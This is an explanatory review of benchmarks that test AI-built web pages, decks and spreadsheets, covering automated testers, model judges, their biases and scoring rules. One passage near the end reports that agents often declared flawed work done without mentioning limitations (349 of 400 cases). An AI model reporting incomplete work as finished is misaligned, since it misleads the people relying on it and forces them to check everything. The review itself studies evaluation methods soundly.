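The starting pages for 70 tasks were 3D simulations, such as a spiral galaxy, taken from the official examples for the graphics library Three.js and similar public demos. The model DeepSeek-R1 built the starting pages for the other 149 tasks, which include dashboards, games and social sites. The requests it was given came from WebGen-Bench and WebDev Arena, a site where people compare web pages made by models.

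WebUIProof's tests involve 97.23% of the required elements, but this coverage is less impressive than it sounds because the requirements came from the same pages. If DeepSeek-R1 left out a feature from the original request, the specification would probably leave it out too, and no test would detect its absence. The agent also had to guess what some elements were for. The specification for a site that generates stock reports describes a tab that "likely switches the display to a summary view".

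The first test for that site requires the download button to produce a report that matches the data on the page. The tester, which runs on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can click the button, but its list of actions doesn't include opening a file. It could therefore pass a button that downloads an empty report, or fail a working button if the download starts without any visible change on the page.

### Building, appearance and interaction

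WebUIProof mainly tests models rather than agents. The model has to write the whole site in a single file, and the benchmark's software then tries to build and run it. The tester rates each requirement as fully met, partly met or not met, and a partly met requirement gets half credit. All the commercial models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the table gives percentages for three of them.

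| Model | Pages | Failed to build | Function | Data display | Design | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 30.4 | 42.2 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 32.2 | 32.2 | 60.2 | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General | 46.6 | 38.9 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3D | 0.0 | 38.5 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3D | 0.0 | 29.4 | 50.0 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
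| Llama 4 Maverick | 3D | 0.0 | 29.3 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 |

On the general pages, the overall score depends heavily on whether the site builds. Dividing each model's score by the share of its sites that built gives a rough score for those sites alone. This is 66% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 76% for Llama 4 Maverick, although Claude has the higher overall score. Llama doesn't necessarily write better code, since the sites it built successfully may have been the easier ones. But the overall score combines two quite different problems, sites that fail to build and sites that build but have faults. An agent that could run its code and read the error messages would probably fix many of the build failures.

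The 3D pages need no build step, and nearly all loaded, but Claude Sonnet 4's pages got no credit on half the tests. Checking only that a page opens, or glancing at a screenshot, would have missed most of these failures.

Tsai and colleagues compared the tester's verdicts with people's on 100 samples for each of three models. The tester and the people agreed on 82 to 86 of each 100. In most disagreements, one side chose "partly" and the other chose success or failure. When the tester was allowed up to 15 actions, it never ran out of time. Its remaining errors came from failing to find an element on the page or from actions that didn't work.

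The paper takes this as evidence against systematic bias. But a tester that can't find a button is likely to report that it is missing, so these errors probably make working sites look worse than they are.

### Planting faults to test the testers

Checking a tester's verdicts by hand doesn't reveal faults that nobody has noticed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) solved this in *GUITAR-Bench* by planting faults themselves. They derived 26 common bug patterns from 3,595 real bug fixes in open-source projects. A model then added similar bugs to 20 web applications. Software replayed the same actions on the original and the altered copy, and kept a bug only if its effect was visible. After people checked the results, 95 bugs remained.

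The testers received a running application and up to 300 actions, but no written tests.

| Model and harness | Bugs whose location it reached (%) | Bugs it reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simple harness | 83.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simple harness | 82.1 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, simple harness | 87.4 | 25.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, simple harness | 71.6 | 6.3 |

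To report a bug, a tester has to reach the right part of the site, do whatever triggers the bug, and recognise that something is wrong. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% of the bugs, triggered 87.8% of those and recognised 87.3% of the ones it triggered:

0.947 × 0.878 × 0.873 = 0.726

In the simple harness, the same model recognised only 61.5% of the bugs it triggered.

In one failure, an application converted 421 to the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and a tester noted that it "works normally". In another, clicking on Alex John's name opened a chat with Taylor, and the tester typed "Hello Taylor!" and continued.

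Other bugs appear only after an unusual combination of actions. In one application, typing in the search box disabled the "Create" button, and none of the six models in the simple harness found this bug.

Written tests, like those in Vision2Web and WebUIProof, would prevent many of these misses because they specify where the tester should go and what to expect. GUITAR-Bench's figures are therefore not error rates for those benchmarks, but they suggest that testers are poor at noticing faults that a written test doesn't cover.

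False alarms are harder to count because the applications already had bugs before any were planted. Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, made 237 reports, and only 31.2% matched a planted bug. Wang and colleagues examined 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described genuine bugs. If the same share held for the rest, about 69% of all its reports would be right, though a sample of 20 is too small to give a reliable estimate. For Qwen3.7-Plus in the simple harness, only two of 20 unmatched reports were genuine.

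Results also vary between runs. GLM-5.3-Flash found between 18.9% and 31.6% of the planted bugs in each of four attempts, and 45.3% when Wang and colleagues combined the results. Benchmark developers could therefore catch more bugs by running each tester several times, but they would also need to check the extra false alarms.

### Testers with and without a checklist

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestBench*, come closer to measuring how testers perform with written tests. They made 100 sites with Lovable, an AI site builder, and kept revising them until they had enough faults. People wrote a checklist for each site and marked every item as a pass or a fail. The testers first had to write their own checklists from the original request:

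| Tester | Faults found (%) | Fault reports that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | 32.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 33.0 |

Part of the problem was that the testers' checklists covered at most 66% of the items on the human checklists. They were especially likely to omit rules that the request only implied, such as not letting two people book the same room at the same time.

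When Kong and colleagues supplied the human checklists, GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the faults, and 61.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's fault reports were correct. Both figures are big improvements, but the testing agents still made many errors. They sometimes mistook a slow page for a broken one, and they tended to pass a feature if they saw no clear evidence against it.

These figures are compatible with the 87.2% accuracy of Vision2Web's tester, even though they look much worse. Suppose a tester makes 100 checks, of which 20 involve a real fault. If it catches 12 of the faults and wrongly fails 8 working features, it is right 84% of the time, but it misses 40% of the faults, and 40% of its fault reports are wrong. Benchmarks should therefore report misses and false alarms separately, which neither Vision2Web nor WebUIProof does.

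Newer models have not solved the problem. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, tested models on 102 sites that Claude Opus 4.6 had built. The testers got a description of each site but no checklist, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, found an average of 42.6% of the known bugs. It worked in three different ways:

| Method | Known bugs found (%) | Reports that matched a known bug (%) |
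|---|---|---|
| Writing code to control the browser | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Using a mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Reading the source code only | 35.9 | 10.6 |

Reading the code revealed almost as many bugs as using the site, but produced far more false alarms. This is a good argument for benchmarks in which agents use the site, even though those agents make mistakes.

Hong and colleagues found that agents discovered many bugs that human testers had missed, so some of a testing agent's apparent errors may be mistakes by the people who checked it.

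### What functional tests leave out

Neither Vision2Web nor WebUIProof scores accessibility, which Hong and colleagues exclude because models apply such criteria inconsistently. A button can work for a tester that clicks on what it sees but be useless to a blind person whose screen reader can't identify it. Vision2Web's visual score can reward poor accessibility, since an exact copy of a design with pale, unreadable text gets full marks. Ordinary code could check some aspects of accessibility, as SlidesGen-Bench does for text contrast on slides.

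The tests check little about security beyond whether users can log in and whether pages are restricted. In Vision2Web's forum test, the tester logs in with only a phone number, so a site that passes may let anyone who knows a host's number post under that host's name. Sending a code to the phone would make the site more secure, but it would then fail the test because the tester cannot receive the code.

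The suites also don't measure how easy a site is to maintain. Vision2Web tells agents to write a design document and instructions for running the site, but neither score covers these or the quality of the code. WebUIProof even requires each general site's code to be in one file, which simplifies testing but would make a large site difficult for a team to change.

Finally, a single tester in one browser can't tell whether a site works for several people at once. InfiniteWeb's sites store their data in the visitor's own browser and have no server behind them, so if one customer buys the last copy of a book, the next will still see it for sale. These sites can pass most of WebGen-Bench's tests because its tester never visits as a second customer.

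## WebDevJudge: how often automated judges agree with people

Functional tests can show that two web sites both work, but not which one people would prefer. Benchmarks often use a model to judge this. Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge to measure how good such judges are. It has 654 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair were made by different models for the same request, and experts labelled one as better or the pair as a tie.

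### From public votes to expert labels

The pairs come from WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages made by models. Li and colleagues started with 10,501 requests and removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests, those that called for little interaction, and those whose pages failed to load. This left 1,713. They sampled 700 of these and discarded 46 during labelling, leaving 654. The requests are real but more demanding than the site's average.

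Two of the paper's authors, both with a background in software, used the pages and labelled them again rather than rely on the original votes. Each of those votes reflects one person's idea of a good page, and nobody checked it.

The WebDevJudge team first labelled 100 pairs without a rubric, then tried rubric trees, which group yes-or-no criteria into branches for the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. For a book-review site, the criteria might include a field for the book's rating and a box that accepts typing. The average tree has about 30 criteria, more than half of them about visible elements. A tree takes about 20 minutes to write by hand, so the team wrote 50 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rest.

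| Comparison | Agreement, ties counted (%) | Agreement, ties excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other, no rubric | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Experts with the original voters, no rubric | 53.0 | 77.4 |
| Experts with each other, human-written rubric | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| Experts with each other, model-written rubric | 90.0 | 95.1 |

### Better judgement or a shared definition?

The increase from 65% to 92% probably came mostly from the rubric making experts apply the same definition of "better", rather than from it helping them discover which page is better.

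Without a rubric, the experts disagreed on 35 of the 100 pairs. In most of these, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 91.3% of the time, so they preferred opposite pages in about six pairs at most.

The guidelines for using the rubrics cover such cases. Annotators should name a winner if they see any important difference, put function before looks unless the request is about design, and use the rubric to decide hard cases. Two annotators who follow these rules will agree more often, whether or not the rules reflect what users want.

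Rubrics can also help experts find real faults. If a review form looks fine but discards whatever the user types, a criterion about typing should lead both experts to notice, while a hurried voter might miss it. But checking can't settle whether a plain page that works is better than a beautiful one with a small fault, because that depends on the priorities set in the guidelines.

A good test would compare the rubric-guided labels with the choices of people who wanted the pages and had spent time using both. Li and colleagues compared experts with voters only before introducing the rubrics, and the experts then chose the opposite page from the voters in 22.6% of the pairs where both picked a winner. WebDevJudge therefore measures how often automated judges agree with two software specialists who share a set of rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists' labels may reflect the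 biases of their profession.

### How the judges did

Li and colleagues tested 17 models as judges in two ways. In pairwise comparison, the model receives the code for both pages, plus a screenshot of each if it can process images. In single scoring, it rates each page separately from 1 to 5 on criteria such as error handling and layout, and the page with the higher total wins.

| Judge | Pairwise (%) | Pairwise, ties excluded (%) | Single scores (%) |
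|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2 | 82.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.4 | 76.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8 | 76.7 | 50.3 |
| Testing-agent pipeline | – | – | 60.6 |
| People | 84.6 | – | – |

A judge that always picked the same side would agree with people about 42% of the time, so single scoring is a weak method for some of these models. It requires a consistent standard for what deserves a 3 or a 4, whereas comparing a pair only requires spotting differences.

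Ties account for much of the gap between the best judges and people. The experts called 109 pairs a tie, and the two pairwise columns together imply that GPT-4.1 labelled only five of those as ties. When the experts preferred one page, GPT-4.1 chose the same page about five times in six.

Rubrics helped the judges much less than they helped the experts. With ties excluded, GPT-4.1's pairwise agreement was 81.3% with a rubric, slightly lower than the 83.5% with rating scales. But in single scoring, a rubric raised its agreement from 69.7% to 74.5%.

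The judges also relied mainly on code, which most users never look at. Removing the code lowered five models' pairwise agreement with people by 3.7 to 10.7 points, while removing the screenshots lowered it by at most 2.6 points.

The testing-agent pipeline turned a rubric into tasks, sent an agent to carry them out on the page, and scored the page from the agent's findings. It did no better than GPT-4.1's single scores, because mistakes in planning the tasks and in carrying them out both affected the score. The agent was more useful as a second check on interactive features. When a feature counted as working if either the agent or a model reading the code found that it worked, GPT-4.1's agreement with people rose from 65.0% to 66.2%.

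### Newer judges and real votes

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 6,858 pairs of pages from Code Arena, a similar voting site. It used the users' votes as labels and kept only pairs in which the user had picked a winner after spending one to ten minutes with the pages.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Agreement with users (%) |
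|---|---|
| Code | 65.6 |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6 |
| Code, a screenshot and a record of an agent using the page | 69.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with the agent's record than without it. A small model that the team trained on 20,160 earlier votes scored about 70%, slightly better than Gemini.

These results are lower than GPT-4.1's 83.5% on WebDevJudge, but matching one user's vote is harder than matching experts who share a rubric. The experts in WebDevJudge matched voters only 77.4% of the time, excluding ties. If a similar limit applies to Code Arena, a judge at 69% has less room to improve than its score suggests.

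Using the page helped Gemini 3 Flash, but it did not help the pipeline in WebDevJudge. One likely reason is that the agents were better. Another is that Chi and colleagues gave the judge the code as well as the agent's record, so the judge could disregard a clumsy click by the agent. The WebDevJudge pipeline relied only on the agent's findings.

### Three failures

**Equivalent features.** One WebDevJudge rubric requires a row of stars for rating "Demonstration". The page has a row for rating "Presentation", which serves the same purpose. Judges are instructed to accept equivalent features, and a person did so, but a model judge and a testing agent both rejected it. The rubric is also partly at fault, since model-written rubrics sometimes name particular categories when the user asked only for "categories", as Li and colleagues note.

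**Feasibility.** A judge also has to decide whether a user could complete a task on a page, such as editing a question or opening a tab. Li and colleagues tested this separately with 502 tasks, of which 279 were possible and 223 were not. The counts below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Possible tasks it rejected | Impossible tasks it accepted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
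| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 83 of 279 | 42 of 223 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 28 of 279 | 97 of 223 | 75.1 |

The agent and the code reader have the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Like WebUIProof's tester, the agent sometimes marks a working feature as broken because of its own failure, as when it overlooked a visible "regenerate" control. The code reader tends to pass broken features, because their code can look right and still not work. The most common fault in the impossible tasks was an element that was present but did nothing.

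Li and colleagues tested whether the order of the two pages affected the judges' verdicts by telling them to ignore it, then swapping the pages. When asked directly for a winner, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict both times for 83.3% of pairs. It favoured whichever page came second in 15.8% of pairs and whichever came first in 0.9%. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first page more often. The inconsistent pairs were no more likely than others to be ties, so the judges weren't just guessing between equally good pages.

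A common way to remove the advantage of one position is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This lowered agreement with people in most of the tests in WebDevJudge, probably because only a sixth of the pairs were really ties, so the rule replaced many correct choices with incorrect ties. Chi and colleagues also judge each pair in both orders but average the two results, which avoids this problem.

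The wording around the options can also sway judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a good and a bad piece of code, and changed only the surrounding wording. Cues about length, authority and other irrelevant matters pulled judges towards whichever option the cue favoured, which raised accuracy if that option was correct and lowered it if not. When a GPT-based judge was choosing between software tests, a distracting cue reduced its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Some of these effects were large enough to change the ranking of models.

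### Agreement about whole systems

Benchmarks usually publish a ranking of systems rather than individual verdicts, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether the ranking from their benchmark, *ArtifactsBench*, matched the one that voters produced on WebDev Arena. It has 1,825 requests for visual and interactive work such as games and simulations. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the code, looks at screenshots taken at intervals, and scores ten checklist items for each request.

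The two rankings had a consistency of 94.4%, compared with 69.4% for WebBench, an earlier benchmark. To calculate consistency, you add up how many places each model moves between the two rankings, divide by the largest possible total, and subtract the result from 1. With 12 models, for example, the largest total is 72. If two pairs of neighbouring models each swapped places, the total would be 4 and the consistency 94.4%. Random orderings of 12 models would have an average consistency of about 34%, so 69.4% is only a moderate match.

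*ArtifactsBench* also reports high agreement on individual pairs. Six models each answered 280 requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 90.95% of the pairs of answers the same way as experienced front-end engineers. On WebDevJudge, the same model agreed with people on only 65.8% of pairs, or 76.7% with ties excluded. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the judge. *ArtifactsBench*, like the PPTAgent study, compared the judge with several people's combined scores, on work that probably varied widely in quality. It also gave Gemini several screenshots, and agreement without them was 79.06%.

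### Why a ranking can survive many wrong verdicts

Suppose people prefer system A's page to system B's in 60% of pairs, with no ties. A judge is right 70% of the time, whichever page people prefer. The arithmetic is the same as for Vision2Web's tester, so the judge picks A in 54% of pairs:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The judge's errors cut A's lead from 20 points to 8, but A is still ahead. Over 1,000 independent pairs, about 300 verdicts would be wrong, yet A would come first more than 99% of the time. Over 100 pairs, A would fail to come first about a quarter of the time. A benchmark would need around 420 pairs for a 95% chance of ranking A first with this judge, compared with around 65 with a perfect judge.

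The same averaging applies to human votes. Individual votes on WebDev Arena often conflict with experts' choices, but a ranking built from thousands of votes can still be reliable.

Averaging over the items in a single output can also improve agreement between judges and people. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building web sites from audiovisual material, compared its judge with people who marked the same items blind. In most parts of the test, the judge and the people agreed on 76% to 82% of the yes-or-no items, while their scores for whole outputs had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. In the part on revisions, they agreed on 69% of the items and the correlation was only 0.36. The judge also scored several parts about 10 points lower than people did, which may not change the ranking of systems if they all lose about the same amount.

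None of this makes a single verdict more reliable. Someone who uses the judge with 70% agreement to choose between two versions of a web page will still pick the wrong one three times in ten.

### When the errors favour one system

The sum above assumes that the judge treats both systems alike. Here is another judge that is right 70% of the time but is harder on A:

| People prefer | Share of all pairs (%) | Judge wrong in these (%) | Judge picks A (% of all pairs) |
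|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 6 |

This judge picks A in only 42% of pairs, so it ranks B first, and adding more pairs would only make this wrong result look more certain. A much smaller bias would also put B first. At an overall accuracy of 70%, A loses its lead once the judge is wrong about more than a third of the pairs that A should win, and therefore about fewer than a quarter of those that B should win.

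Position bias can favor one system if a benchmark always shows that system first, but it largely cancels out if the order is random. A judge's preference for a quality that one system has more of does not cancel out. *ArtifactsBench* ranks o3-mini higher than voters did because the model's code is robust and easy to extend. Half of the benchmark's checklist concerns code, while voters mostly see the finished page. Code quality may be a good reason to value o3-mini, but the higher ranking is a poor prediction of what users will choose. Similarly, a judge that rejects unfamiliar labels will deduct more points from a system that words its pages unusually.

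A judge may also favour models from its own family, though the recent evidence is mixed. In *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions, Claude Opus gave all eight systems higher scores than Gemini did. The gap averaged 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was largest for a Qwen model, which is related to neither judge. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than a Qwen judge with every model, and the difference was greatest for GPT-6 Luna, a model from its own family.

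Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In WebDevJudge's pairwise comparisons, the models generally agreed with each other more than 75% of the time, but none agreed with the experts more than 70.3% of the time, so they evidently shared many errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight judges did worse than one small model trained on people's preferences.

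Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had the small model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 short answers three times each. The model gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.275.

Benchmark developers can check for one-sided errors by having people judge a sample of pairs for each system and then reporting how often the automated judge wrongly rejects that system's work.

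## KNOWS: documents, slides and spreadsheets built from web research

KNOWS (Gill and colleagues, September 2026) uses ordinary code for most of the grading and a model where the question needs judgement, which gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Its tasks are longer than PresentBench's because the agent has to find its own sources on the live web. The agent then works through a browser to build a document, deck or spreadsheet in Google's office programs. Of the 110 tasks, 45 end in a spreadsheet, 40 in a deck and 25 in a document.

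### A deck for the seventh grade

In one task, the agent makes slides for a teacher who wants to introduce the history of video games to a seventh-grade class. The title slide needs the topic in large, bold, dark-orange text, the teacher's name and a background image with a credit. The agent must divide the subject into five sections, find a reliable source for each, and make a slide from it with a bold-italic heading, bullet points, an image on the right and a citation in the lower left. A final slide recaps the main ideas and invites questions.

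Gill and colleagues split each task into checkpoints, which are milestones in making the artefact, and each checkpoint into steps that the agent either passes or fails. The task for this deck has four checkpoints and 22 steps.

| Checkpoint | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 6 | The topic is large, bold and dark orange |
| Content slides | 8 | The bullet points come from the source |
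| Summary slide | 4 | It is the last slide |
| Content visuals | 4 | Each image has a credit under it |

The paper shows 12 of the 22 steps, and none of those tests whether a 12-year-old could follow the text. Tasks in the benchmark have between 9 and 70 steps, with an average of about 25.

### Seven types of check

The steps fall into seven types. The examples for information retrieval and web visits come from a task on tracking share prices, and the others come from the video games deck.

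| Type | Share of steps (%) | Example | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 30.7 | The summary slide comes last | Code |
| Information retrieval | 27.5 | The past price of each share is right | Code, with some tolerance |
| Formatting | 12.2 | Headings are bold and italic | Code |
| Content | 8.4 | The bullet points come from the source | Mostly a model |
| Spatial | 7.3 | The citation is in the lower left | Code |
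| Web visit | 7.0 | The agent opened a page listing the largest technology companies | Code or a model |
| Visual | 6.8 | The image suits the topic | Code if there is a reference image, otherwise a model |

Code can read the fonts, colours and positions of objects directly from Google's programs. For instance, a text box counts as being at the top of a slide if it starts within the top 20% of the slide's height. Google Docs doesn't provide positions, so there the grader converts the page to an image and searches it for the object.

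For some of the coded checks, a model rechecks the work if the code fails it. This allows good work to pass when a brittle test would reject it. But the model can only change a fail to a pass, so any scoring errors it introduces raise scores.

Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the steps into types and was instructed to count a check on an event's name as information retrieval, even though the user supplies the name. Pass rates for information retrieval are therefore only a rough guide to how well an agent searches.

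### Debugging the graders

Every task has its own grading program, which the team built in five stages:

1. A person completes the task, producing what the paper calls a gold standard artefact.
2. Claude Code drafts the grader from the task and a library of shared checking tools. Its drafts always contained mistakes or missed steps.
3. The person corrects the grader until it gives the right verdicts on the human-made artefact.
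4. A reviewer asks for further fixes before approving it.
5. The team runs the grader on an artefact made by Comet, the AI browser from Perplexity, and fixes the remaining problems.

The third stage shows that a grader accepts one good answer, but the grader may still reject a different good answer or accept a bad one. The fifth stage helps with both problems, but it debugs the graders on Comet, which KNOWS also ranks. If the team removed checks that unfairly failed Comet's approach, similar faults that affect only other agents could remain. Debugging on an agent outside the comparison would have avoided this.

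### Four scores for the same work

Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and an agent passes kⱼ of the Sⱼ steps in checkpoint j. KNOWS reports four scores:

- **Success rate:** 1 if the agent passes every step in the task, otherwise 0.
- **Successful checkpoints:** the share of checkpoints in which the agent passes every step.
- **Checkpoint fraction:** (1/C) × Σ(kⱼ/Sⱼ), the average share of steps passed in each checkpoint.
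- **Step fraction:** Σkⱼ / ΣSⱼ, the share of all steps passed.

Here is an invented result for a short deck about volcanoes:

| Checkpoint | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Title slide | 2 of 2 |
| Content slides | 3 of 6 |
| Summary slide | 1 of 2 |

The success rate is 0 because four of the ten steps failed. One of the three checkpoints is complete, so the second score is 33.3%. The checkpoint fraction is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 66.7%, and the step fraction is 6/10, or 60%.

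Gill and colleagues describe the step fraction as the loosest of the four measures, but here it is lower than the checkpoint fraction. It is also lower in most of their overall results, because agents tend to do worse on checkpoints with many steps, which count for more in the step fraction.

### Results

The table gives overall percentages. BrowserGym is an open-source harness, and Atlas is OpenAI's AI browser.

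| System | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| BrowserGym, with GPT-5.5 | 0 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| BrowserGym, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| BrowserGym, with Claude Opus 4.7, no screenshots | 0 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 |

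Comet succeeded on three of the 110 tasks (2.7%), all of them document tasks. The other agents succeeded on none, but a difference of three tasks is weak evidence that Comet is better. Its lead on the partial scores is large, and these scores are useful for comparing agents that rarely complete a task with full success.

Missing records may also partly explain the low success rate. Comet doesn't provide its browsing history, so the team couldn't score 114 steps that depend on it, 104 of them in spreadsheet tasks. The paper's failure analysis counts these steps as failures. If the published success rate does too, the affected spreadsheet tasks could not have succeeded, however good the spreadsheets were.

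Claude Opus 4.7's checkpoint fraction was 27.5 points higher in Comet than in BrowserGym. Gill and colleagues conclude that the harness matters at least as much as the model, and note that the commercial products handled complex pages and pop-up ads better. But the size of the effect varies a lot between benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live web sites.

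The number of tasks also overstates their variety. The team wrote 22 seed tasks and made five versions of each, so the task for a deck about video games also appears in versions about gene editing and the planet Mercury. One weakness can therefore count five times. Comet passed only 61% of the checks on an artefact's structure, its lowest rate for any type of check that ran. But 84 of its 124 failures on these checks came from a single seed task. Without those 84, the rate would be 83%, about the same as for its best type.

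These models are no longer the newest, and newer ones probably don't share all their limitations. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, got a partial score of 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working from screenshots. The tasks come with short instructions and the files the agent needs, so the result suggests that newer agents can operate the programs, but it doesn't show whether they can research a subject and turn it into a good deck.

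### The deck that passed 59% of its steps

One of Comet's decks had a step fraction of 59% and a checkpoint fraction of 54%, but it completed only 14% of its checkpoints. Gill and colleagues call the deck "a visual mess" and practically unusable. In other tasks, Comet produced a document full of deeply nested bullet points and a spreadsheet with broken formulas and no proper charts.

An unusable deck can score this well because most steps check only one property. A title can be bold and dark orange even if an image covers half of it, and a citation can be in the lower left even if it covers the last bullet point. Some tasks include a step that checks for overlapping elements, but failing it lowers the step fraction no more than failing to italicize a heading.

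All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite fault. If Smith's deck lacked only one image credit, she could add it in a minute, but the deck would score the same as an empty file. The score also depends heavily on how finely the designers divide the task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, would complete 28% of 25-step tasks but only 3% of 70-step tasks.

Grader errors also matter more under this rule. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of good steps, a flawless 25-step artefact would pass only 60% of the time.

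Whether partial credit or complete success better reflects usefulness depends on whether anyone will check the work. If a person will check and finish it, partial credit makes sense, though none of the four scores measures how long the repairs take, which is what matters to that person. If nobody will check it, complete success is the better measure. Agents often give people little help in deciding whether the work needs checking. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, so a teacher who received such a deck would have to check all of it to find the fault.

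A better rule is to decide in advance which faults should earn a zero. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web searches, marks some criteria as critical. If part of an answer fails a critical criterion, that part scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average of its non-critical criteria. For Smith's deck, the critical criteria could be legible slides and bullet points that match their sources, while the colour of the title could be non-critical. A deck with overlapping text would then score zero, while one with a missing credit would keep most of its marks.

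People also score much lower when they have to get everything right. On 30 of the *Mind2Web 2* tasks, human participants had an average partial score of 79% but fully succeeded only 54% of the time. Newer models still show this gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests in a simulated software company but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

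### Why the second kappa is barely higher

To check the graders, an expert who had not built them judged 100 steps from artefacts by several agents. The expert then judged another 100 decisions, all made by a model.

| Sample | Agreement (%) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| All types of step | 82 | 0.64 |
| Steps judged by a model | 89 | 0.69 |

Agreement is seven points higher in the second sample, but κ rises by only 0.05. The formula for κ can be rearranged to give the agreement expected by chance:

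pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the two samples, this gives:

(0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.50

(0.89 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.65

Chance agreement was therefore much higher in the second sample, which happens when one verdict is more common than the other. If the grader and the expert had the same pass rate, 50% chance agreement would mean that each passed half the steps, while 65% would mean that each gave the same verdict, probably a pass, on about 77% of the steps. If chance agreement had stayed at 50%, agreement of 89% would have given a κ of 0.78.

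The model-judged steps did no worse than a mixture that includes checks by code. With only 100 judgements in each sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. Coded checks can also be wrong, for example if they look for a citation in the wrong text box.

Gill and colleagues say their figures are in line with those of similar benchmarks, including the one introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The judge in that study agreed with people about 85% of the time on whether an agent had completed a whole task. In KNOWS, the 82% agreement is for single steps, so the expert would dispute four or five verdicts in a typical task of 25 steps.

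Some of those disputes may be the expert's mistakes. In *Mind2Web 2*, a human evaluator and the automated judges disagreed on 35 of 720 items. An experienced developer of the judges reviewed these and attributed 27 to human error, and the paper's figure of 99% correctness for the judges depends on that review. The developer may have been inclined to side with the judges, but long artefacts are tiring to check, so human errors are plausible. The error rate of the single expert in the KNOWS study is unknown, and a second expert would have shown how closely two people agree.

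### Realistic according to whom?

The first requirement for a KNOWS task is realism. While writing a task, its author had to confirm that a real user might want it done and that automating it would save time. Another team member then reviewed it. Ideas for tasks came from Google's template categories and from brainstorming, sometimes with a language model. The process did not require people in the relevant occupations, such as teachers, wedding planners or financial advisers, to confirm that they would make the request.

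Other requirements probably made some tasks less realistic. Each task needs a visual or spatial element, and the form that guided authors listed ways to add one, such as asking for certain words to be struck out. One finished task asks for a reading list from a course web page, with any link that appears on more than one lecture slide in bold, italic, 12-point and "dark cyan 1". This tests careful formatting well, but few lecturers would ask for it.

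The requirement to work through a browser is also artificial, because a user who wants a deck has no reason to care whether the agent made it in one. When Artificial Analysis gave the best models code tools instead, they scored two to three points higher at a third to half of the cost.

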